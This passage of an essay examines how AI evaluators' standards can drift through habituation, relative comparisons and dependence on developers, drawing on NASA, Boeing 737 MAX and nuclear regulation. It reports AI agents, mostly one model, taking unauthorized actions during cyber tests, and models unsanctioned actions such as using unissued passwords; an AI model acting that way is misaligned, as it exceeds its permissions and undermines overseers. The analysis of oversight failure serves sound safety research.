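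The board gave several reasons why the lesson of Challenger had faded. The shuttle program lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, and NASA cut its safety staff. Those who remained depended on the program they were supposed to supervise. The headquarters safety office never received the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended.

The reforms also gave people confidence, and one of them made the problem worse. After Challenger, NASA began to label familiar problems "in-family" so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention. Foam loss had happened so often that it counted as in-family, so it got less scrutiny.

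This is strong evidence that continuity alone doesn't protect a standard. NASA still had its original requirement, years of photographs and a public report on a very similar failure. But it had no systematic procedure for tracking trends, and the board was surprised by how long the agency took to assemble the figures. Staff hadn't noticed two of the foam losses until the board asked them to review the old images. One important difference is that NASA, unlike a government evaluator, was judging its own launches and had a schedule to keep.

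The board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker support for her theory than it seems, because she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) points out. The board's list of foam losses still shows the growing acceptance, whether or not one accepts her theory.

A more serious difficulty is that researchers study Challenger, Columbia, the Boeing 737 MAX and the best-known reactor cases because they ended in disaster. Other organizations may have accepted one anomaly after another and been right to do so, but their decisions would have attracted less study. The known cases can therefore show how a standard slips, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

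Some evidence comes from cases that went better. When NASA found wiring faults and cracked parts that could clearly destroy a shuttle, it stopped launching, sometimes for months. So it could resist normalization when the link to disaster was obvious. Vaughan later studied air traffic control as a "negative case", a system that mostly gets things right (Vaughan 2023, *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*).

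The shuttle's final years are harder to interpret. The 22 flights from 2005 to 2011 passed without major incident, according to Sigma Pi Sigma's *Space is Hard*, although foam came off again on the first of them. "We were lucky," a NASA manager told a conference, according to SpaceNews. NASA had lost two shuttles in the previous 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 more safely even without improving anything.

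### Why the steps tend to go one way

If acceptance were a series of independent judgments, some would tighten the standard and others would loosen it. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) why standards tend to loosen. He pictured people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The organization runs out of money if they cross the first, the staff have more work than they can manage if they cross the second, and there is an accident if they cross the third.

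Managers try to save money, and staff look for easier ways to do the job. Both efforts move the work closer to the point where accidents happen, which is harder to see than a budget or a long working day. Layers of protection can make that point even harder to see, because someone can weaken one layer without any immediate effect.

An evaluator that tests more models each year is under both kinds of pressure, and the harm from lighter testing may not appear until a dangerous model gets through. Dependence on the companies can also push the evaluator toward lighter testing.

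Rasmussen's model predicts the direction of drift but not its speed. A NASA article (2013) describes a similar pattern at the agency, where success encouraged engineers to trim safety margins until failures made them cautious again. Relying on a disaster to restore an AI evaluator's standards would be a poor arrangement.

People's judgments can also shift without any pressure to save money or time. David Levari and colleagues tested this in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (*Science*, 2018). Participants looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For one group, about half of the early dots came from the blue end of the range, and the researchers gradually reduced this to 6%. As blue dots became rare, participants started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the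 researchers warned participants about the change or paid them to be consistent. Judgments shifted in the same way when other participants assessed whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

In those experiments, people became stricter as the thing they were looking for became rarer. Escalating AI behavior raises the opposite case, where the thing becomes more common, and the researchers tested that only with dots. When they made blue dots more frequent, participants called some dots purple that they would previously have called blue. An evaluator should worry about a shift in that direction, but judging colors is very different from judging an AI system's conduct. The participants also had no written criteria or old results to consult. An automated grader with a fixed rubric should be less prone to this shift, although people still have to decide which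 of its results are alarming.

### How small increases get past a relative test

Comparing each model with the previous one can fail even if every measurement is exact and no one's judgment shifts. Suppose an evaluator counts the actions a model takes without permission, such as using a password nobody gave it, and flags the model only if its rate is more than 1.5 times the previous model's. If the first model takes 2 such actions per 1,000 tasks and the rate rises 1.4-fold with each generation, the evaluator never flags any of the later models.

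| Generation | Unsanctioned actions per 1,000 tasks | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 3.9 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 7.7 | 1.4 times | 3.8 times |
| 5 | 10.8 | 1.4 times | 5.4 times |
| 6 | 15.1 | 1.4 times | 7.5 times |

The evaluator never flags a model, although the sixth generation misbehaves about 7.5 times as often as the first. A stricter limit would only partly help. With a limit of 1.3, the evaluator would flag this series but not one in which the rate rose 1.25-fold each generation, and that rate would still almost quadruple after six increases. In general, if the limit is r, the rate can grow by a factor of up to rⁿ over n increases without a flag. With a limit of 1.5, six increases could raise the rate more than elevenfold.

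If the evaluator instead compares every model with the first, using the same limit of 1.5, it flags the second generation and each one after it.

Such a fixed reference also produces false alarms, some of them by chance. Suppose the evaluator knows the original rate precisely, and a new model's true rate is still 2 per 1,000. In a test of 1,000 tasks, the evaluator would expect 2 unsanctioned actions and flag the model at 4 or more, which would happen by chance about 14% of the time. Over six unchanged models, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 60%. Testing each model on 10,000 tasks instead lowers these figures to about 1% and 8%.

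Chance also affects the relative rule. In a real test, the measured increase would sometimes exceed 1.5 when the true increase was 1.4, and the evaluator would raise an alarm. But if its staff then repeated the test on a larger scale and measured 1.4, they would correctly apply their rule and dismiss the alarm.

Larger tests can't prevent false alarms caused by changes in the tasks. If the evaluator doubles the length of its tasks, a model has about twice as many opportunities to misbehave in each, so its rate of misbehavior per task may double even if its conduct is the same. Under the relative rule, the evaluator would flag one model and then accept the higher rate. With the fixed reference, it would flag every later model too, and its staff might soon stop paying attention to the flags. The evaluator could avoid this by adopting a new baseline, but it should first run the same model on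 both the short and long tasks to check that the longer tasks account for the whole increase.

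## What does dependence on the companies do to an evaluator?

Unlike NASA, a government evaluator usually needs another organization's permission to examine what it judges. A company can let it test a model before release and can later withdraw that access. For more than fifty years, economists and political scientists have studied public bodies that rely on the industries they watch. They warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers such a body toward the industry's interests.

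### How an industry can win over a public body

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", because companies have more reason than the public to fight over rules. Suppose a rule costs each of 50 million households a dollar and brings five companies $10 million each. The companies will pay for a campaign to keep it, and hardly any household will write a letter opposing it. Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and tighter where trucks threatened the railroads' business.

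The imbalance in Stigler's theory also applies to the UK institute, because a few developers gain a lot from a mild report while everyone shares the risk of a missed danger. But the institute cannot grant the subsidies, fixed prices or protection from competitors that the industries in his theory wanted.

Stigler said little about how an agency gets away with favoring a company when elected politicians are in charge of it. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole argued that it can do so because it knows more than the politicians do. In their model, a company profits if the legislature thinks its costs are high. The agency sometimes finds proof that the costs are low. It can show the legislature this proof or hide it, but it can't forge it.

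If secrecy is worth 10 to the company, and any favor loses a fifth of its value on the way to the agency, the company can offer the agency up to 8 for its silence. The legislature then has to either give the agency a reward worth at least 8 for speaking up or change the rules so that the company gains less from the secret. Laffont and Tirole concluded that an industry has the most influence where it benefits from politicians' ignorance.

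This describes AI testing quite well. Ministers can't run the tests themselves. An evaluator would struggle to invent a dangerous result, because the company could repeat the test and contradict it. But the evaluator could leave out a real one, and few people would know. So if a company's influence distorts the reports, it will tend to make them understate the danger.

Companies can also influence evaluators without doing them favors. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak argued that regulators pick up the views of people they identify with, look up to or know. He thought this mattered most when a question was complex and the evidence didn't settle it. Whether a test result is "concerning" is that sort of question. The evaluator's staff who answer it often trained alongside the people who built the model, go to the same conferences, and may think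 the leading companies do the best work.

People also agree when they are both right, which is a problem for Kwak's idea. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the book containing his chapter, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), complained that scholars were too quick to see capture whenever an agency did something an industry liked. They wanted anyone alleging capture to say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could disprove, and to show that policy had moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. They also wanted evidence that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. They added that capture comes in degrees, and that a partly captured agency may still do more good than harm.

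By that standard, an evaluator can drift without being captured, for example if its staff simply get used to alarming results. Cultural capture is especially hard to prove because the companies may never have intended to influence anyone.

### When does softening a finding pay?

A company can influence an evaluator without offering anything improper, because the evaluator depends on access to the company's models. An evaluator that loses access can't warn anyone about the next model before release, so even staff who care only about public safety have a reason to keep the company happy.

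A small model shows when that reason wins. The evaluator softens a finding if

Δp × V > C

where Δp is the added chance that candor will cost it access, V is the value of that access, and C is the value of candor. C includes the harm that a plain warning could prevent, and the damage to the evaluator's reputation if someone later discovers that it held back.

Suppose an evaluator values access to one company's unreleased models at 100 points and a plain account of a particular finding at 10. There is a 5% chance that the company will stop sharing its models after a mild report and a 20% chance after a blunt one. Being blunt therefore adds an expected loss of 0.15 × 100 = 15 points, more than the 10 points gained, so the evaluator softens the report. It would publish the blunt version if the added risk were below 10 percentage points.

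The answer changes if the law guarantees access or if several companies cooperate:

| Situation | Expected cost of candor | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| One company, voluntary access | 0.15 × 100 = 15 | Softens |
| One company, legal right to the model but not to extra help | 0.02 × 50 + 0.15 × 50 = 8.5 | Publishes |
| Four equally useful companies that decide separately | 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 | Publishes |
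| Four companies that would all leave together | 0.15 × 100 = 15 | Softens |

The second row assumes that a legal right cuts the added risk of losing the model itself to 2 percentage points. But a company that has to hand over a model can still refuse to supply a version without safeguards, or to let its engineers explain an odd result. In the table, this help makes up half the value of access. If it were worth 65 of the 100 points, the expected loss would be about 10.5, and the evaluator would soften the report despite the legal right.

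Having four cooperating companies helps much more, as long as each decides independently. If one leaves, the evaluator keeps three quarters of its access. The protection weakens as the others become more likely to follow, and with these numbers it fails once that likelihood passes about 56%.

An evaluator that behaves like this softens only some findings. When candor carries a 15-point penalty, it still reports plainly on any finding worth more than 15 points. Blunt reports about dramatic incidents are therefore weak evidence that it reports moderate findings just as bluntly, and drift would begin with the moderate findings.

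Dependence can also combine with habituation. If the staff value a finding at 20 points when it first appears, and 10% less each time it recurs in a new model, they value it at 14.6 points by the fourth model. They now soften it, although the danger is the same and the company has put no more pressure on them.

The weakest part of the model is Δp, which an evaluator can only guess. It might be close to zero, because a company that shuts out a government tester after a critical report looks as if it has something to hide. Companies may also have to explain themselves in public. In October 2026, members of Parliament questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with the UK institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

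### The evaluators' ties to the companies

A company can give an evaluator much more than an early copy of a model. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that in September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. The testers also got early safeguards and data on the classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic then used their findings to change its defenses. An evaluator that lost this help couldn't easily replace it, and in Britain companies provide all of it voluntarily.

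The US center also relies on agreements. In August 2024 it arranged with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before and after release. It renegotiated and extended its agreements in May 2026. In any renegotiation a company can ask for easier terms, though the evaluator can also ask for more access.

In the United States, however, the companies need things from the government. In June 2026 it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models over cybersecurity concerns and kept the restrictions for weeks, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that by July the government was also deciding which organizations could use the companies' most sensitive models. The White House called the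 arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Shutting out a US government tester would therefore be risky for a developer. This gives the US center less reason than the UK institute to fear the companies and more reason to fear the politicians it answers to.

Companies may also influence an evaluator through the right to review a report before publication. A company has good reasons to check a draft for trade secrets or details that would help attackers, but if it can also object to the conclusions, it could influence them. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, and said that this wasn't true of its other reports. The full terms of the British and American government agreements appear not to be public, so outsiders can't tell how much say the companies have. Publishing those terms would have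 little downside and would help readers judge future reports.

People also move between the companies and the evaluators. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US institute in its first years, had worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, had also worked there. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's former chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A competent evaluator would be hard to staff any other way, since few people outside the leading companies have trained large models.

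Kwak's theory implies that such people will tend to see things as their old colleagues do. But at the October hearing, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told Parliament that they had left because of safety concerns. Irving has also criticized AI companies publicly, telling the Guardian that they lack security "that would prevent an adversarial country from stealing the models" (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Irving had left the institute by then, so the remark doesn't show how freely its current staff can speak.

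Moves from government to the companies may matter more, because officials who hope for a job at a company have a reason to stay on good terms with it. The clearest recent case is outside the institute. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The committee chair, Chi Onwurah, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether any conflicts were too serious to manage by having Clifford step aside from particular decisions. The case doesn't show that the companies have influenced any test.

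The institute and the companies also do research together. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million whose backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Google DeepMind expanded its research partnership with the institute that December. The rest of the British government has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. In February 2025 ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic on using its models in public services. A minister who wants investment and better services from a company may be less keen to hear bad news about it, even if the testers are willing to report it.

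### The withheld models of September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. Both are versions of the same model, but Mythos lets vetted researchers do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic hadn't given Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before the launch, although it had given access to comparable American organizations. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before release.

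British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist and aligning themselves with the Trump administration. In public, the government was careful not to criticize Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) carried a Cabinet Office statement that the institute still worked closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier. Anthropic did not explain the reported decision to withhold access. The EU's cybersecurity agency also had no access to Mythos 5.1, and had just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks.

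On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to cover these three models, but neither company confirmed this.

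The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Yet OpenAI had given the institute GPT-6 Astra before release at the start of the month. The American tests may have been finished by then, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official made it sound.

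The White House soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) called this a sign of a softer American attitude toward international safety work. Butcher credits the reversal to Narayan's behind-the-scenes lobbying. In November the institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra days before OpenAI published its safety documentation, so at least one of the two companies had resumed early access.

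The interruption lasted about six weeks, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. That is short for a government, but the two companies released at least five new models in that time.

### Was it retaliation?

The timing of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5's successor looks suspicious. Weeks earlier, in August, the AI Security Institute had published an account of AI agents taking unauthorized actions during its cyber tests. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and the institute called the behavior "possible, sustained, and new".

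There is no direct evidence that the first event caused the second. Anthropic acknowledged the episode, said that failures in its model's behavior and in security controls had both contributed, and was still reviewing the institute's transcripts in September. The timing is also weak evidence, because the institute publishes unflattering findings so often that almost any decision to withhold a model would come within a few weeks after one.

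American policy is a better explanation. The White House asked for this restriction, a British official confirmed the request, and it covered OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. According to Stan's account of the Politico report, Anthropic appeared to be complying with the request, but Butcher writes more definitely that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict access.

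Ticong points out that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organizations after a US government review, yet the institute was allowed to test that model. American policy may have tightened after that. Anthropic may also have become more cautious about outside testing, since it paused some external cyber evaluations after the August incident. But caution alone wouldn't explain why it gave American organizations access.

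Reporters also disagree about how much choice the companies had. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" them to stop sharing models, while most others write that it asked. The companies could have refused a request, but few businesses would want to refuse a government that had recently stopped their foreign customers from using their products.

These events fall well short of the proof that Carpenter and Moss demanded, which is evidence that the companies acted in order to influence the institute and that its work then moved toward what they wanted. The September events do show how easily the institute can lose access to several companies at once. In the small model, four cooperating companies protect an evaluator because they decide separately, but one request from the White House made two of the most important companies decide together.

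The affair could influence the institute even if nobody meant it to. Suppose its staff had assumed that a blunt report adds 5 percentage points to the risk of losing access. They would bluntly report a finding they thought was worth a 10-point risk. After September, they might see a one-in-four chance that the August report was why they had no access to Mythos 5.1, and decide that, if so, a blunt report adds 50 points. Their estimate would then rise to 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 50, or about 16 points, and they would soften the next finding of the same worth. Anthropic could have made this less likely by explaining its decision.

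The institute's language since then shows little sign of such an effect. In a November letter to the Prime Minister, quoted by The Straits Times and published at Burnham's request, the institute warned that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". But this warning was about the whole industry, and at about the same time Anthropic's own chief executive was proposing a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A better test would be whether the institute criticizes a particular company's next model as plainly as it did in August.

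### How much does the dependence matter?

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called the Mythos 5.1 decision "just the start of what is to come". He expected Washington to come to see early access for foreign institutes as a way to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal counts against this prediction, although the government could withdraw access again. McBride also thought it "unserious" for any British strategy to rely on the UK institute for more than two years. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that depends on companies volunteering for tests "has no teeth". He wants tests to be compulsory, which would be harder for Britain than for the United States because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes, American and Chinese firms beyond British jurisdiction make most of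 the most advanced models.

Without permission, an evaluator can test any model that is on sale, and it can download open-weight models and run them on its own computers. A company can therefore take away only what early access adds. If testing after release is worth 40 of the 100 points, the company controls the other 60. The evaluator's expected loss from candor then falls from 15 to 9, which is just low enough for it to publish a finding worth 10.

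The value of this fallback depends on the model. The institute could have bought access to Fable 5.1 like any other customer and studied the same underlying system. But Fable's safeguards would have blocked much of the work the testers most needed to see, and Mythos 5.1 wasn't on general sale. Testing after release also comes too late to fix a safeguard before people use the model. Open-weight models avoid the access problem, but on cyber tasks they run several months behind the best private ones, so an evaluator learns more from them about what attackers can already do than about what is coming.

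Close contact with the companies also gives an evaluator knowledge that outsiders lack. Narayan defended the practice in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, where he described working directly with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". This is a strong argument, because an evaluator without that contact would miss flaws and might raise alarms about problems that a company's engineers could easily explain. But testers can also learn from such explanations to dismiss results they should worry about, and it is hard to tell the difference during the conversation. It would help if the evaluator recorded its own judgment before hearing the company's, because it could then see how often those conversations made it less worried and whether they ever made it more worried.

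Defenders of the institute can also point out that a company gains less by influencing it than by influencing a regulator, because it doesn't license models, fine anyone or decide who may enter the market. But a mild report from a respected government body is still valuable to a company with a model to sell, and it may persuade ministers that they don't need new laws. The institute is also easier to influence than a regulator, because it has no legal power to insist on access.

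The companies may soon have more reason to influence the institute's work. In November 2026 the government set aside another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of public services, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham also announced that the institute would publish details of new international safety standards for other governments to discuss, and he asked the companies to work with the institute on them. If governments adopt those standards, companies will gain far more from a lenient definition in them than from a mild test report.

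## What happened to long-standing regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors?

The UK institute is only three years old, so nobody knows how it will judge models after decades of dealing with the same companies. American and Japanese regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors have dealt with the same companies for that long. They could also ground an aircraft or shut down a plant without anyone's cooperation, and investigators have since read many of their internal documents.

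### How Boeing's employees came to certify Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new American airliner before airlines can fly it. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so for more than fifty years it has let some of the manufacturers' employees do part of the checking on its behalf. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report on an 18-month investigation, explains that the FAA meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood items and keep anything new or safety-critical for its own engineers.

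During the 737 MAX project, the FAA delegated more and more of the certification work to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. An FAA office of about 45 people, 24 of them engineers, oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who held the delegated authority. Boeing paid those employees, and in its 2016 survey of them, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

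An agency can have good reasons to hand over more tasks as its engineers get to know a design, but Boeing was still changing this one. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on the reading of a single sensor, and a faulty sensor could therefore set it off. The House committee found that the FAA missed several warnings:

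| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to react to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic"; federal guidance assumes 4 seconds | No evidence that anyone told the agency |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | An employee acting for the FAA agreed to the plan, with no evidence of telling the agency |
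| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS | Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know this let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| 2016 | An employee acting for the FAA raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | The employee did not pass them on |

Boeing had no legal duty to report the simulator result. The FAA's audits of delegated work were also unlikely to find such problems. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the audits often concerned paperwork errors rather than serious dangers. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, unions representing FAA staff warned that audits after certification would probably miss unsafe features.

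The agency also judged the aircraft largely by how it differed from earlier 737s. The first 737 received its certificate in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. An international panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes found no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support newer safety standards. One exemption let Boeing leave out a crew-alerting system that has been common in newly certified aircraft since 1982. Judging an aircraft this way is much like comparing each AI model only with its predecessor. It's unclear how much difference a fresh certification would have made. Experts told a committee set up by the Transportation Secretary that it would not have produced a safer aircraft, but an engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect".

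### The decision to keep the aircraft flying

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA issued a directive to pilots on 7 November and finished an analysis of the remaining risk on 3 December. The FAA predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the software, even with the directive in force. It expected a fix by July 2019 and let the fleet keep flying in the meantime.

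The estimate of 15 crashes covered a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft over several decades. The House committee gives the period as 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45. That works out at one crash in roughly 9,400 or 14,000 aircraft-years, where an aircraft-year is one aircraft in service for a year. At Boeing's delivery rate, the aircraft in service would have flown only about 250 aircraft-years between the analysis and July. On the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash before the fix was therefore about 2 or 3%, which helps explain why officials found the risk tolerable.

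The next crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. The same figures put the chance of a crash that soon at 1% or less. The FAA may have been unlucky, but its estimate was probably much too low. It assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly to a fault that Boeing's own test pilot had failed to handle. The 737 MAX had also probably flown fewer than 200 aircraft-years before the first crash. One crash is weak evidence, but it should have made a rate of one in thousands of aircraft-years look optimistic.

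The FAA's top safety official, Ali Bahrami, told House investigators that he didn't know the details of the analysis but thought his staff had done it properly. He defended the decision to wait by saying "pilots are part of the system". In February 2019 he and his colleagues had told two members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". Aerospace America reports that Steve Dickson, who later ran the FAA, told Congress the agency had thought its directive was enough. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had.

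### What the inquiries found, and what the FAA has delegated since

The House committee attributed the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" to regulatory capture. It found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's certification staff, 56% said outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety.

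Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Transportation Department's inspector general also found failures that had led the FAA to miss the flaws in MCAS, as Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. Some of the committee's evidence fits concealment better than capture. The officials who approved the change to the manual didn't know Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, so Boeing didn't have to win them over.

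The FAA's review in early 2019 found no violation of its regulations. The agency's written rules had stayed in place while its knowledge of the aircraft got worse. An AI evaluator could have the same problem if it kept its test plan but learned less from the company each year.

Delegation also has a better record than this one case suggests. From 2010 to 2018, while the FAA relied on it heavily, American airlines had one passenger death. The committee thought this success had made both Boeing and the agency complacent. That may be true, but the record also means that a regulator can be too lenient with one manufacturer while the system as a whole remains very safe.

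After the crashes, the FAA took back some of Boeing's authority to certify its own jets as airworthy, and it has since returned that authority. The agency took over the final safety checks on each new 737 MAX in 2019 and on each new 787 in 2022 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). In December 2020, Congress passed a law reforming aircraft certification, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. In January 2024, a panel flew off a 737 MAX in midair, and the FAA limited how many of the jets Boeing could build each month.

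In September 2025 Boeing and the FAA began alternating weeks on the final checks. The following July the FAA said that their findings had been similar, and gave Boeing back the authority to certify all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft as airworthy. By then the FAA had also raised the production limit from 38 aircraft a month to 47. The decision concerned aircraft leaving the factory, so it gives little evidence of whether the FAA would now catch a flaw like MCAS in a new design.

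This looks more like recalibration than drift, since the agency announced the change and first spent about ten months comparing Boeing's checks with its own. But Boeing and the FAA worked in different weeks, so they would mostly have checked different aircraft, and Boeing's staff knew the FAA was watching. The comparison would have been more convincing if both had checked some of the same aircraft without seeing each other's results.

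The FAA has been less open about its decision after the Lion Air crash. In 2022 a National Academies of Sciences panel recommended 13 improvements to how the agency estimates risk. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA declined to discuss with the panel the December 2018 analysis that had prompted the review.

### Davis-Besse and the cost of a shutdown

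Operators of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had to begin a shutdown within six hours of determining that the reactor was leaking, according to testimony by NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power. This rule protected the public only if someone looked for leaks, and much of the area to inspect was out of reach while the reactor was running.

In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, was worried about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Such cracks had already been found at plants similar to Davis-Besse. NRC staff drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down and inspect its nozzles by 31 December. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refueling stop at the end of March. The NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until 16 February 2002.

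Inspectors found cracked nozzles and, on 7 March, a pineapple-sized cavity that boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten into the lid. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the hole went through six inches of carbon steel to the thin stainless steel liner. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of Congress, called it the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

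An NRC team found that signs of corrosion had been present since at least 1998, and that FirstEnergy had missed several chances to notice them. So the extra weeks of operation probably added little to the hole. But when the NRC agreed to those weeks, it relied on FirstEnergy's account of a lid that the company had failed to clean and inspect properly. The NRC weighed the risk of cracked nozzles without knowing that most of the steel beside one of them had corroded away.

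The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for what an early shutdown would cost FirstEnergy (ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*). In a letter the next month, the NRC (2003) called the report "seriously inaccurate and misleading". The agency said staff had drafted the order as a precaution and that it later became unnecessary. According to an attachment to the letter, considering the owner's costs was consistent with one of the agency's performance goals.

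A regulator may reasonably consider the cost of a shutdown, since shutting down over every small doubt would also do harm. But FirstEnergy could calculate the cost of six lost weeks fairly well, while nobody could reliably estimate a danger that nobody had inspected. The NRC would have been in a better position if it had decided, before FirstEnergy asked for more time, how much uncertainty about the nozzles would require a shutdown.

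### Fukushima and the regulator that followed

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

Japan's parliament set up an independent commission on the Fukushima accident, which held 900 hours of hearings and concluded that NISA's relationship with TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The commission's summary, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, states that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cause a total loss of power at the site. In the early 1990s, before NISA existed, the government's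 Nuclear Safety Commission had told plant operators that they didn't need to plan for such a blackout, then asked them to write a report explaining why they didn't need to.

The Japanese standard became less adequate because it stayed the same while evidence of the danger grew. An evaluator would make a similar mistake if it kept its computing budget for tests fixed while attackers spent more. The commission blamed the regulatory system more than any individual's competence, so replacing a few officials would not have been enough.

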